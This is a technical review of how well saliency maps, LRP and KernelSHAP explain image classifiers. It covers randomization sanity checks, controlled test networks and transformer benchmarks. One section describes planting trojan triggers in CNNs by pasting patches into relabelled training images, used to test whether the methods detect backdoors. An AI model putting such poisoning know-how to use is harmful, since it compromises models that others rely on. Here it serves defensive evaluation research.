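Because saliency maps use absolute values, they can stay the same when the sign of the network's output is reversed. If we change the output of the three-pixel network from h1 − h2 to −h1 + h2, the class score goes from 3 to −3 and the gradient from (0, 3, −1) to (0, −3, 1), but the saliency map is (0, 3, 1) in both cases.

A second test randomizes the labels instead of the weights. The researchers trained new networks on shuffled labels until they had memorized over 95% of them, then compared the maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. The gradient×input maps changed mainly in sign, and the shape of the digit was still clear.

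The paper also compares the maps with the output of an edge filter and finds that they can look strikingly similar. A simple untrained network shows why. It slides one 3 by 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. That pattern is the same for every pixel in a uniform area but changes at an edge, and the gradient changes with it. A crisp outline in a saliency map can therefore come from the convolutions, even if the network has learned nothing.

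Researchers still use cascading randomization to check new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to the maps of its own transformer design.

### Why some LRP maps barely change

Sixt and colleagues ran the test on LRP and related methods, most of which failed. With VGG-16, maps made with the z+ rule stayed nearly the same after the researchers reset some of the convolutional layers. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) also reports that an LRP map of a bird kept the bird's shape after several blocks of VGG-16 had become random.

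In the three-pixel network, for example, the z+ rule passes three quarters of h1's relevance to x1 and one quarter to x2, and all of h2's relevance to x1. The output layer determines only how much relevance each hidden unit gets, and the z+ rule never gives the two units shares of opposite sign. So x1 receives between 75% and 100% of the relevance whatever the output weights are, as long as at least one hidden unit contributes positively.

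Suppose the reset changes the output from h1 − h2 to 0.5·h1 + h2. The class score happens to stay at 3, but h2 now raises the score instead of lowering it.

| Map | Original network | After the reset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency | (0, 3, 1) | (1.5, 1.5, 1) |
| LRP, 0-rule | (0, 3, 0) | (4.5, −1.5, 0) |
| KernelSHAP, reference 0 | (1, 2, 0) | (3.5, −0.5, 0) |
| LRP, z+ rule in all layers | (2.25, 0.75, 0) | (2.5, 0.5, 0) |

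The first three maps change a lot. The z+ map barely moves and keeps the same ranking.

In a deep network, every extra layer narrows the range of possible maps. The z+ rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix of non-negative numbers at each layer. Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix C of rank 1, provided that the matrices approach a limit that has no zero column and no two columns at right angles. A rank-1 matrix is the product of a column c and a row γᵀ, so for any relevance v arriving from the layers above:

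C·v = c·γᵀ·v = (γᵀv)·c

The term in brackets is a single number, so the later layers can change the strength or sign of the map but not its pattern c. Rescaling the map for display removes any change in strength.

Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the researchers measured how close such networks come to this limit. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with two different sets of random numbers, passed both down through the network, and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 if they have the same pattern. They tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network, using 200 images. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the methods, including LRP with α = 2 and β = 1, which the proof does not cover because its matrices have negative entries. Convergence on VGG-16 was weaker with α = 5 and β = 4, but large values of α and β also made the maps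 noisy.

The 0-rule did not converge, and according to Sixt and colleagues, neither does the gradient. They add that black-box methods such as SHAP cannot have the problem of convergence because they send nothing backwards through the layers, though they did not test KernelSHAP.

They also compared maps for the correct class and a random class on the same photograph, without changing the weights. The converging methods gave almost identical maps, with an SSIM close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. This result is perhaps more damaging, because a map that is the same for "cat" and "dog" cannot explain why the network classified the photograph as "cat".

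Mixing rules helps only partly. With the 0-rule in the fully connected layers and the αβ-rule below them, resetting VGG-16's weights mainly changed the brightness of broad areas in its maps, while the fine details stayed. On ResNet-50, the mixture did not prevent convergence across the whole image.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that these methods represent the input information used in a decision, rather than scoring each input. If so, their maps may still be useful, but it is a mistake to read them as attribution maps.

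### Noisy maps pass most easily

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues, several of whom had helped develop LRP, defended the methods that fail the randomization test. They began from a conflict between that test and a deletion test. For the deletion test, they used three CNNs and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and replaced the 30 highest-scoring squares of each image with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did much better on this test than the gradient and gradient×input, but worse on the randomization test.

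Their first objection concerns SSIM. For a patch of maps A and B, the index contains this product:

(2μ_A·μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) · (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ is an average, σ² a variance, σ_AB the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If the two maps are unrelated noise, σ_AB is about zero and the second fraction is very small. A method that drew new random scores each time would therefore get a nearly perfect result without using the network. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so part of their good result may not depend on the weights.

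The second objection is that resetting the upper layers leaves the lower layers unchanged, and a faithful map should reflect what they still compute. For instance, if the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, that pixel cannot affect the network's output, whatever the upper weights are.

In a ResNet, skip connections also carry each block's input around the block's weights and add it to the block's output. When Binder and colleagues reset one layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores from before and after the reset were clearly correlated, and the LRP maps barely changed.

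Strongly active neurons also tend to stay influential under random weights. Suppose two groups have the same number of neurons, but the activations in one are five times as large. If random weights give the strong group a positive weighted sum, the weak group's sum has about a 6% chance of exceeding it. Regions that excite the lower layers will therefore often dominate the output both before and after the reset.

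The result can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put two objects in each image, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognize the first and another to recognize the second. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. This version of the test gave no reason to prefer the gradient over guided backpropagation.

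Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomization affects a method's maps but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. That seems right, because a lower similarity score may mean only that a map is noisier.

Their argument is less convincing as a reply to the comparison of two classes. The classes share the same lower layers, so their maps should be somewhat similar, but not almost identical. The deletion test also doesn't show that the LRP maps were class-specific. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, and blurring that object will lower the class score even if the map would have highlighted it for every class. This could explain why a method can do well on deletion and badly on randomization.

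### When the calculation changes but the map does not

*Playing the Network Backward* measures what happens inside the backward pass. Because it treats the αβ-rule as a game, it can describe a map as the result of many weighted paths from the class score to the pixels. It compares the distributions of paths in two networks with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no path in common.

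Under cascading randomization, the distance jumped at the first reset layer and then stayed near its level for fully random networks. The maps still kept some of their structure. On ViT-B/16, the αβ-rule's maps had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals after full randomization, the highest of any method in the comparison. On VGG-16, the ε-rule's maps had a correlation of 0.341. For individual images, the distance between the paths was almost unrelated to the similarity of the maps.

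The backward calculation depends on the weights, but much of that information is lost when the paths are summed at each pixel. This helps to locate the problem but does not fix the map, as the paper acknowledges, and a person looking at a heatmap still sees only the sums. It would be more useful to know whether the distribution of paths could be used to answer questions that the map can't, which the paper says still needs its own benchmarks.

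### Grids with disconnected cells

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, extended their 2022 tests, adding larger CNNs and several configurations of LRP. They arranged four ImageNet photographs in a 2 by 2 grid and computed a map for the class of one of them. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the correct cell:

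L = positive attribution in the correct cell / positive attribution in the whole grid

If the four cells contain 6, 2, 1 and 1 units of positive attribution and the first cell is the correct one, L is 0.6. Attribution spread evenly across the cells gives 0.25.

The test used three versions of the grid, with 2,000 maps per method for each version. It used photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence.

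- In GridPG, the network sees the entire grid, so any cell can affect any class score. Two photographs of different dog breeds may both support "terrier", and a faithful map would then highlight both and lose marks for it.
- In DiFull, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head. The other three cells cannot affect the class score, so any attribution there is certainly wrong.
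- In DiPart, each cell has its own head, but the head can still respond to nearby parts of neighbouring cells.

In DiFull and DiPart, the top left and bottom right photographs also belong to the same class. A map that highlights everything resembling that class, whether or not the network used it, would split its attribution between the two and score about 0.5.

All three of this report's methods should do well on DiFull simply because of their formulas. The gradient is zero in a disconnected cell, and LRP passes relevance only along existing connections. Exact Shapley values are also zero there, although KernelSHAP can give a disconnected cell a nonzero score if it samples too few coalitions. Methods that work on a network's internal feature maps are the ones at risk. In one of the researchers' examples, Grad-CAM, which weights the last feature maps by their gradients, wrongly highlighted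 a butterfly in a disconnected cell.

GridPG detects a different mistake, which is giving the same map for all four classes in the grid. The z+ rule nearly does this in a deep network. The four cells' shares of that map add up to 1, so the average score is exactly 0.25, no better than an even spread. The same method could get a perfect score on DiFull, where relevance can't leave the correct cell.

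Rao and colleagues report that LRP can outperform every other method they tested, but only with carefully chosen rules and parameters. They also report that its performance depends on the network's architecture and on how the network is coded.

They also found that some comparisons between methods are unfair. Grad-CAM usually explains only the last part of a network, whereas a saliency map goes back to the pixels, which is harder. When they applied methods at the same layer, the differences between some of them nearly vanished. Smoothing the maps also made some methods considerably better at localization. As with ROAR, a baseline might score lower than a new method only because the baseline's map is finer-grained.

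### Hand-built networks and removable parts

Researchers can cut connections in a trained network, but they usually do not know what the remaining weights compute. *AttributionLab* (2023) avoids this problem by using hand-built networks, whose designers know exactly how every input affects the output.

The three-pixel network is a very small example of such a test. Its saliency, LRP and KernelSHAP maps differ even though we know every weight, so the designer also has to decide what the scores should measure.

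A designer can also build a network to test for a known weakness in explanation methods. If the network outputs 1 only when two marks are both visible, a good map should give credit to both. The designer could instead cap the output so that either mark alone is enough to reach the maximum. When both marks are visible, the gradient is then zero for each, so a gradient map gives credit to neither.

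*FunnyBirds* (2023) controls the images instead, using synthetic birds whose parts can be removed. Erasing the beak from a photograph leaves a patch of a kind the network may never have seen, but a computer can draw a complete scene with a beakless bird. If the training images also include birds with missing parts, a drop in the class score when the beak is removed is better evidence that the network relied on the beak.

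Removing one part at a time can still miss parts that matter. Suppose a bird's beak and tail are each enough to identify its species, so the class score is 1 if either is visible and 0 if neither is. Removing just one leaves the score at 1, so a tester would conclude that neither matters. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, would give each part about 0.5, because a part adds 1 to the score if it is revealed first and nothing if it is revealed second. The tester would have to remove both parts together to see that KernelSHAP's map was reasonable.

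### Planted watermarks and brightness

Clark and colleagues used trained CNNs and ordinary photographs, but controlled what the networks could learn. Of the three methods, they tested only LRP.

As described earlier, a watermark was a useful clue for one group of networks, a useless addition for the second, and absent from the training images of the third. The researchers measured each map's average importance in the watermarked area, divided by its average over the whole image. They then calculated how much of the variation in this ratio came from the test image and how much from the network's training:

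| Source of variation | LRP, ε-rule | LRP, αβ-rule | GradientSHAP | Edge filter | Raw image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watermark visible in the test image | 67% | 54% | 63% | 39% | 51% |
| Training, all three groups | 8% | 15% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Training, useful or useless watermark | 3% | 3% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The two control maps score zero for training because they do not use a network. The attribution methods score above zero, so they detect some difference, but their scores are small compared with the effect of simply having a watermark in the picture.

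The order of the three groups is also a problem. The explanations gave the watermark the most importance in networks that had never seen one, although the networks trained to use it lost far more accuracy when it stopped being a reliable clue. Some importance is justified in the networks that had never seen a watermark, because it lowered their accuracy slightly. A useless watermark can matter too, since a network that detects it may be able to correct for the pixels it covers. But it is hard to see why these effects should count for more than using the watermark as a clue.

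A second experiment, on 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, changed the brightness of whole images. The networks received each image as hue, lightness and saturation. For one group of networks, the researchers darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. These networks relied heavily on brightness. Their AUROC was 0.97 on similar images but 0.64 when brightness was no longer correlated with the class.

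If the maps reflected this reliance on brightness, the lightness channel should have had a larger share of the importance in that group than in the others, but there was no notable difference. For every method except deconvolution, the share instead rose and fell with the brightness of the test image. The reliance was strong enough here that the maps should have shown it, though the share is a crude measure. Most of an animal's shape is visible in the lightness channel, so the channel is useful even to a network that doesn't rely on overall brightness.

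The ε-rule's dependence on brightness probably comes from its close relationship to gradient×input. Comparing a map with the raw image would reveal this dependence, so the raw image is a good control map to use alongside random scores.

### Planted triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested all three methods in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted "trojans", which are hidden rules that make a network give a particular wrong answer when an image contains a trigger. One trigger was a smiley face that made the network label any photograph "bullfrog". The others included a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry.

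To plant these four rules, the researchers pasted a 64 by 64 patch into one in every 3,000 training images, changed the labels, and trained the network for two more passes through the data. They varied the patches' colours and positions and blurred their borders so the network could not rely on a sharp edge. The triggers then worked on 92% to 98% of the validation images.

The attribution test used 100 photographs with a trigger, two CNNs (ResNet-50 and VGG-19), and 16 methods from the Captum library. The correct map was 1 on the trigger patch and 0 everywhere else. Each method's score was the pixel-by-pixel correlation between its map and the correct one. An edge filter served as a control.

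Only occlusion beat the edge filter consistently. Saliency, LIME, Shapley value sampling and two other methods beat it on average, but only modestly. Casper and colleagues do not list LRP or KernelSHAP among the methods that beat it. This is a poor result for established methods, given that the patch covered 8% of the image and controlled the answer almost every time.

The gap between KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling is suspicious, though, because both estimate Shapley values. With the same regions and reference input, they should agree once each has enough samples. The researchers used the library versions unmodified, so KernelSHAP's result may reflect the number of samples more than Shapley values themselves. The LRP result again applies only to the rules the software used.

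The map that the test treats as correct is also only an approximation. A network may recognize the smiley face by its eyes and mouth alone. If it used only a quarter of the patch, a map marking exactly that quarter would have a correlation of only 0.48 with the supposedly correct map. Two of the four triggers also work on only one class of photograph. One of them, the green star, makes the network label a wallet "orangutan" but is supposed to have no effect on other objects. A network that follows this rule depends on both the star and the wallet, so a faithful map would mark both, and the test would count the marks on the wallet as errors.

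### From a planted cue to an ordinary photograph

A planted trigger is an easy case in one respect, because a single compact patch is enough to determine the network's answer. Occlusion suits such cases because it covers one area at a time. In an ordinary photograph of a zebra, the head, the legs or any section of stripes may be enough for the network to classify the image, so covering one of them might barely change the class score. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion struggles with very small features, large features and sets of features. Its success with their patches is therefore little evidence of how well it would work on the zebra.

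Failures are more informative, provided the method had reasonable settings. If a method misses a smiley face that changes the classifier's answer more than 90% of the time, there is little reason to trust it to find a weaker cue. But a failure may be specific to one kind of question. For example, a map that does not distinguish between classes could still show which parts of a photograph the lower layers respond to.

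The altered networks may also differ from ordinary ones in ways that matter. Planting the trojans lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points, and networks learn such rules unusually strongly. A DiFull network has separate heads that nobody would build for normal use. It can show that a method assigns scores to pixels that cannot affect the output, but it does not test how the method divides credit among the pixels that can.

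Artificial cases are most useful when they closely resemble the real problem. A hospital worried that its classifier relies on labels printed on X-rays could train several copies of the network on images in which similar labels correlate with the diagnosis to different degrees. If a method's maps don't distinguish the copies that use the labels from the others, a map of the real classifier that doesn't highlight the labels is not evidence that the classifier ignores them.

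## Comparisons on Vision Transformers in 2026

Gradient saliency maps and KernelSHAP run on a Vision Transformer (ViT) without changes, but LRP needs new rules. Its rules for CNNs assume that a neuron adds up its inputs with fixed weights. Attention and layer normalization, which occur throughout a standard ViT, compute their weights or scaling factors from the image, so under the CNN rules the relevance scores no longer add up to the class score.

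### Why conservation fails

Layer normalization rescales the list of numbers that represents a patch. It subtracts the list's mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ:

y_i = (x_i − μ) / σ

If every x_i doubles, μ and σ double too, and y stays the same. Scaling the list therefore has no effect on the class score through this layer, and the relevance that gradient×input sends back through it adds up to zero:

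Σ_i x_i · ∂S_c/∂x_i = 0

The list (3, 1) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so it normalizes to (1, −1). If the score is 2·y1 + y2, where y1 and y2 are the normalized values, it equals 1. Any list of two numbers with the larger one first normalizes to (1, −1), so the score's slope with respect to each input is zero. The relevances are therefore (0, 0), although the score is 1.

The usual remedy is to treat σ as a constant during the backward pass. In the example, y1 becomes (x1 − x2)/2 and y2 becomes (x2 − x1)/2, which makes the score (x1 − x2)/2. The relevances are then 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to 1 again.

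Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) use this remedy in *HiLRP* to extend LRP to newer transformer designs. They warn that a single normalization layer that the software fails to patch can set the relevance sum to zero without any error message, so their code stops if it finds one.

Attention causes a different problem. To update one patch, the network compares that patch's query with the key of every patch j, which gives a number Z_j for each comparison. A softmax turns these numbers into weights A_j, and the output O is the weighted sum of the patches' values V_j:

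A_j = exp(Z_j) / Σ_k exp(Z_k)

O = Σ_j A_j · V_j

Both A_j and V_j depend on the image. When two such quantities a and v are multiplied, gradient×input assigns a·v to each, so the attributions sum to twice the product.

### Two rules for attention

The simpler solution, which Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022, treats the attention weights as constants. All the relevance then goes through the values, in the same proportions as for a neuron with fixed weights:

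R(V_j) = (A_j · V_j / O) · R(O)

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, also tries to explain the weights. Nishankar and colleagues give its formulas in their 13-method benchmark. It first divides the relevance of each product A_j · V_j equally between the two factors. It then passes the weights' share back through the softmax with a first-order Taylor expansion:

R(Z_j) = Z_j · Σ_k (∂A_k/∂Z_j) · R(A_k) / A_k

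The slope of the softmax is A_k·(1 − A_k) when j and k are the same and −A_j·A_k otherwise, so this simplifies to:

R(Z_j) = Z_j · (R(A_j) − A_j · Σ_k R(A_k))

Because Z_j is itself a product of a query and a key, AttnLRP divides its relevance equally between them.

Suppose two patches have Z = (2.1, 1), weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and values of 4 and 0. The output is 3, and its relevance is also 3.

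| Rule | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value path | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| AttnLRP, through the values | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| AttnLRP, through the softmax | 0.79 | −0.38 | 0.41 |

The value-path rule conserves relevance but gives the second patch a score of zero, even though removing that patch would shift all the attention to the first and raise the output from 3 to 4. AttnLRP's negative score for the second patch reflects this competition for attention, but its scores add up to 1.91 instead of 3.

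AttnLRP's scores also depend on an arbitrary offset in the softmax inputs. Lowering both entries of Z by 1 leaves the attention weights unchanged but changes the second patch's score through the softmax from −0.38 to 0. Gradient×input has the same weakness when the pixel encoding changes.

In an ablation on 200 images, *HiLRP* found that the value-path rule kept 0.82 of the relevance, compared with 0.29 for the AttnLRP softmax rule. It therefore uses the value path, although the softmax rule localized objects better on an ordinary ViT. *Playing the Network Backward* also uses the value path in its own method. Replacing it with a plain gradient through the attention block worsened localization in all three settings and improved none of the faithfulness scores. That experiment did not test AttnLRP's softmax rule, which did very well elsewhere in the same study.

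### All three methods on the same 565 photographs

*Playing the Network Backward* compares gradient saliency, LRP and KernelSHAP on ViT-B/16 under the same protocol. The test set has 565 photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, and each photograph has an exact outline of the object. The researchers tuned the methods on 50 other photographs, one per class. For each method with a grid of settings, they chose the configuration that did best on three localization measures and the one that did best on three faithfulness measures, then ran each once on the test set.

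The results below use the configurations tuned for localization. For LRP with the γ-rule, these were γ = 2 and ε = 0.1. Gradient saliency has no settings to tune. KernelSHAP was not tuned and ran at one fixed setting, with 80 superpixels.

| Measure | Gradient saliency | LRP, γ-rule | KernelSHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel flipping, first 20% (lower is better) | 8.08 | 6.64 | 7.50 |
| Selectivity (lower is better) | 6.03 | 4.45 | 5.14 |
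| Pointing game (higher is better) | 0.361 | 0.873 | 0.961 |
| Share of the map on the object (higher is better) | 0.411 | 0.644 | 0.565 |
| Seconds per image | 0.02 | 0.08 | 6.71 |

The pixel-flipping score is the average class score while the test replaces the first fifth of the pixels, about 1% at a time. Selectivity is similar but removes squares of 39 by 39 pixels until the whole image is gone.

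LRP did best on both faithfulness measures. The 95% confidence intervals for pixel flipping do not overlap: 6.44 to 6.83 for LRP, 7.35 to 7.65 for KernelSHAP and 7.94 to 8.22 for the gradient.

KernelSHAP filled hidden superpixels with the image's average colour, and the pixel-flipping test also replaced pixels with the average. Such a match helped KernelSHAP a great deal on the three-pixel network, so an unfavourable reference input is probably not why it came second.

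Coarse superpixels also do not seem to be the main reason for LRP's lead, although they are a disadvantage when a test removes pixels in small steps. LRP was still clearly ahead in the selectivity test, where each square contains 1,521 pixels, more than twice as many as an average superpixel.

Both tests ranked pixels by the absolute value of their scores, which may understate how well LRP and KernelSHAP perform, because their maps contain both positive and negative scores. The study has no control map, so it is unclear how much better the gradient's 8.08 is than the result of a random order.

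Guo and colleagues, by contrast, found that KernelSHAP ranked well above LRP for DeiT. The two studies used different networks, measures and LRP settings, which may explain the disagreement. Guo and colleagues did not tune LRP and drew only ten coalitions for KernelSHAP, so *Playing the Network Backward* gives better evidence of how well the two methods can perform, though it covers only one transformer.

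### Why flat regions win the pointing game

In a KernelSHAP map, all pixels in the top-scoring superpixel tie for the highest score, and the pointing game counted a success if any of them was on the object. On ViT-B/16, the median size of the tied region was 1,031 pixels.

Suppose the top superpixel has 1,000 pixels, with 50 on a zebra's leg and 950 on the grass behind it. The test counts this as a complete success, although a random pixel from the superpixel would be on the zebra only 5% of the time. A saliency or LRP map usually has a single highest pixel, so it succeeds only if that pixel is on the zebra.

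The appendix of *Playing the Network Backward* therefore reports pointing game scores calculated in two other ways. The first picks one pixel at random from those tied for highest. The second averages every map over 16-by-16-pixel squares before scoring, which gives all the methods the same resolution.

| Pointing game on ViT-B/16 | Gradient saliency | LRP, γ-rule | KernelSHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
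| Any tied pixel counts | 0.361 | 0.873 | 0.961 |
| One tied pixel at random | 0.361 | 0.873 | 0.833 |
| After averaging over squares | 0.382 | 0.968 | 0.903 |

LRP outperforms KernelSHAP under both alternatives. Averaging over squares helps LRP considerably, probably because it removes isolated peaks outside the object. It barely helps the gradient, so a few stray pixels are not the gradient's main problem on this network. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored 0.706 before the averaging over squares and 0.835 after.

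Superpixels also make KernelSHAP maps look stable when the network changes. The researchers reset every convolutional and linear layer of ViT-B/16, leaving the query, key and value projections and a few other parts as trained, and compared the maps before and after. The edges in the KernelSHAP maps had a correlation of 0.867, compared with 0.234 for LRP and 0.041 for the gradient. The superpixel outlines come from the photograph, so resetting the weights doesn't change them. KernelSHAP's ranking of the pixels did change, with a rank correlation of only 0.131.

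### Tuning for faithfulness, and the CNN results

The choice of tuning goal changed LRP's results, especially on VGG-16. These are the scores for the first 20% of pixel flipping, where lower is again better. The range of class scores varies between networks, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Network | Gradient saliency | LRP, tuned for localization | LRP, tuned for faithfulness | KernelSHAP |
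| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 | 8.08 | 6.64 | 6.40 | 7.50 |
| VGG-16 | 10.96 | 10.07 | 7.89 | 12.82 |
| ResNet-50 | 5.91 | 4.53 | 4.43 | 5.81 |

Both LRP columns use the γ-rule, and three of the four CNN configurations combine it with other rules in some layers. On VGG-16, changing the tuning goal improved LRP by 2.18 points, more than the difference between the gradient and KernelSHAP. Tuning LRP for localization and then testing it for faithfulness could therefore make it look much weaker than it is.

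On ViT-B/16, the best γ was 2 for localization but 0.1 for faithfulness. Using 0.1 instead of 2 lowered the share of the map on the object from 0.644 to 0.614. It also slightly worsened selectivity, from 4.45 to 4.60, even though selectivity was one of the three faithfulness measures used for tuning. The 50 tuning images may have been too few to choose reliably between similar settings.

On ViT-B/16, the faithfulness-tuned version of AttnLRP scored 6.12 on pixel flipping, the best result of any method in the comparison. This suggests that a map can be faithful without conserving relevance, since AttnLRP's softmax rule lost most of the relevance in the *HiLRP* ablation.

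The ranking of KernelSHAP and the gradient was less stable than LRP's lead. In pixel-flipping, KernelSHAP did clearly better than the gradient on the transformer and clearly worse on VGG-16, while their confidence intervals overlapped on ResNet-50. When the test removed squares instead, KernelSHAP beat the gradient on all three networks. Its poor pixel-flipping score on VGG-16 may therefore reflect the small pieces that the test removes more than what the network uses.

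The methods ranked in the same order on a second set of photographs, Pascal VOC 2012. ViT-B/16 does not have the VOC classes, so the researchers explained the closest ImageNet class, such as "sorrel" for a horse. Across 2,743 image-class pairs, the pixel-flipping scores were 2.37 for LRP, 3.03 for KernelSHAP and 3.17 for the gradient.

The researchers' own method, an adaptation of LRP's αβ-rule, placed a larger share of its map on the object than any other method tested in all three networks. On ViT-B/16, its share was 0.711, compared with 0.644 for the γ-rule. However, the researchers tried 672 configurations of their method on that network and only 15 of the γ-rule. Using separate test images guards against overfitting, but the larger search still gave their method more chances to find a good setting.

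The configuration that led on localization was less faithful than the version tuned for faithfulness. It scored 7.48 on pixel flipping, about the same as KernelSHAP, while the tuned version scored 6.78. The researchers acknowledge that existing LRP rules are more faithful than their proposed method. Their evidence for LRP is more credible because it does not favour their own method.

One setting of the new method controls how strongly relevance concentrates on the largest contributions. As the researchers increased this concentration, the share of relevance inside the object's outline rose from 0.461 to 0.723. The pixel-flipping score first improved from 7.42 to 6.97, then worsened to 7.64. Past a certain point, sharpening the map put more relevance on the object but made the map a worse guide to which pixels the class score depended on.

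### Do rankings carry over between architectures?

Most evidence about attribution methods comes from CNNs, so Nishankar and colleagues tested whether it applies to transformers. Their preprint, *Does Explainability Transfer?*, runs 13 methods on eight trained networks, using the same ImageNet photographs and scoring rules. The networks include ResNet-50, which is a CNN, the standard ViT-B/16, Swin, which restricts attention to small windows, MobileViT, which mixes convolutions with attention, and EfficientViT, which replaces the softmax with a linear calculation that takes less compute.

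When the methods were ranked by the pointing game on each network, the mean rank correlation across all pairs of networks was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48). Identical rankings would give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The correlation between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT was only 0.17.

Part of the disagreement may be due to chance. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods that could run scored at least 0.92, so small errors can change their order. The networks also range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of architecture and size. Still, a correlation of 0.35 is too low to justify choosing a method for a transformer based on its rank on a CNN.

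The pointing game is a lenient test of gradient saliency in this benchmark because it uses boxes around the objects, and a randomly chosen pixel falls inside the box about 61% of the time. A stricter measure is the share of the saliency map that falls inside the object's exact outline.

| Network | Saliency, pointing game | Saliency, share inside outline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
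| ViT-B/16 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Swin-B | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Random map | 0.61 | 0.18 |

On ViT-B/16, the highest pixel of the saliency map falls in the object's box only slightly more often than chance. But 30% of the map falls inside the object's outline, compared with 18% for a random map, so the map as a whole carries some information about where the object is. The drop does not occur on all transformers, since saliency did better on MobileViT than on ResNet-50.

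Saliency maps were also less stable on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50. The benchmark added small changes to each image and measured how much the map changed relative to its original size. The largest change averaged 0.77 on ResNet-50 and 2.69 on ViT-B/16. SmoothGrad was steadier, at 0.24 on ResNet-50 and 0.70 on ViT-B/16. It also scored 0.85 in the pointing game on ViT-B/16. SmoothGrad takes more passes than the plain gradient, but it seems a much harder gradient baseline to beat on a transformer.

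The benchmark includes neither KernelSHAP nor classic LRP, and it tests AttnLRP only on ViT-B/16, so the figure of 0.35 is weak evidence of how LRP or KernelSHAP would rank. Captum's LRP would not run on any of the eight networks, but *Playing the Network Backward* ran LRP on both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 with other software. LRP's lead in pixel flipping did carry over between the three networks in the other study.

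*HiLRP*, also a preprint, contains a similar table of pointing-game scores, but it does not independently confirm the benchmark because all four of its authors also worked on the benchmark. For the networks in both papers, the baseline scores are the same except for GradientSHAP and AttnLRP. For example, AttnLRP scores 0.83 on ViT-B/16 in the benchmark and 0.78 in *HiLRP*.

The papers also give different sample sizes for these scores, 1,000 images in the benchmark and 100 in *HiLRP*. If the sample was 1,000 images, saliency's 0.65 on ViT-B/16 has a margin of error of about 0.03 and is slightly better than the random floor. If it was 100, the margin is about 0.09 and the score is consistent with chance.

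*HiLRP* reports the highest average pointing-game score for its own method. The method leads on PVT-v2 and the larger EfficientViT, with scores of 0.98 and 0.97, but it scored 0.70 on ViT-B/16, below AttnLRP and SmoothGrad. The objects in the dataset's photographs are mostly large and central, and a fixed blob in the centre of the image beat every attribution method, including the paper's own, on two other localization measures. A high localization score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a method has found what the network uses.

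### When Faithfulness Correlation shows nothing

Faithfulness Correlation, the test that removes random sets of pixels, averaged close to zero for every method in the benchmark on every network, between −0.072 and 0.085. A statistical test across the eight networks found no evidence that any method was consistently better than another (p = 0.57).

*HiLRP* attributes this to the robustness of modern transformers. If hiding an important region barely changes the class score, there is too little change for the correlation to measure. That may be part of the reason, but ResNet-50 had the same problem, with averages between −0.024 and 0.054. Removing pixels can also distinguish methods on a transformer, since *Playing the Network Backward* found clear differences between them when it removed up to a fifth of the pixels from images given to ViT-B/16.

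The test's settings are a more likely cause. Each random set had only 224 features, less than half a percent of the pixels in the image. Removing so few scattered pixels should hardly affect any classifier, transformer or not. But larger sets alone are not enough to fix this. Guo and colleagues used sets 14 times as large on CNNs and also found correlations near zero.

The benchmark also drew only 20 sets per image, down from the software's default of 100. If two quantities are unrelated, the correlation over n pairs varies by chance with a standard deviation of about:

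1/√(n − 1) = 1/√19 = 0.23

The scores for individual images had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25, almost exactly what we would expect if the maps were unrelated to the changes in the class score.

Both papers compare the methods' averages with this spread between individual images, which makes it too easy to dismiss the averages as noise. An average over 1,000 images should vary by only about 0.007, so a value of 0.085 would be far outside chance. An average over 100 images should vary by about 0.023, and the results look more like noise. The test across networks does not depend on this comparison, so the main conclusion still holds that Faithfulness Correlation does not identify a better method under these settings.

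The benchmark's other faithfulness measure removes pixels in order of their scores, 448 features at a time, and correlates the scores with the changes in output. It separated the methods somewhat better, but the differences were not quite statistically significant after a correction for testing five measures (p = 0.055). Saliency had the highest correlation on MaxViT (0.307) and a slightly negative correlation on ViT-B/16 (−0.050).

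### Lost relevance and agreement with Shapley values

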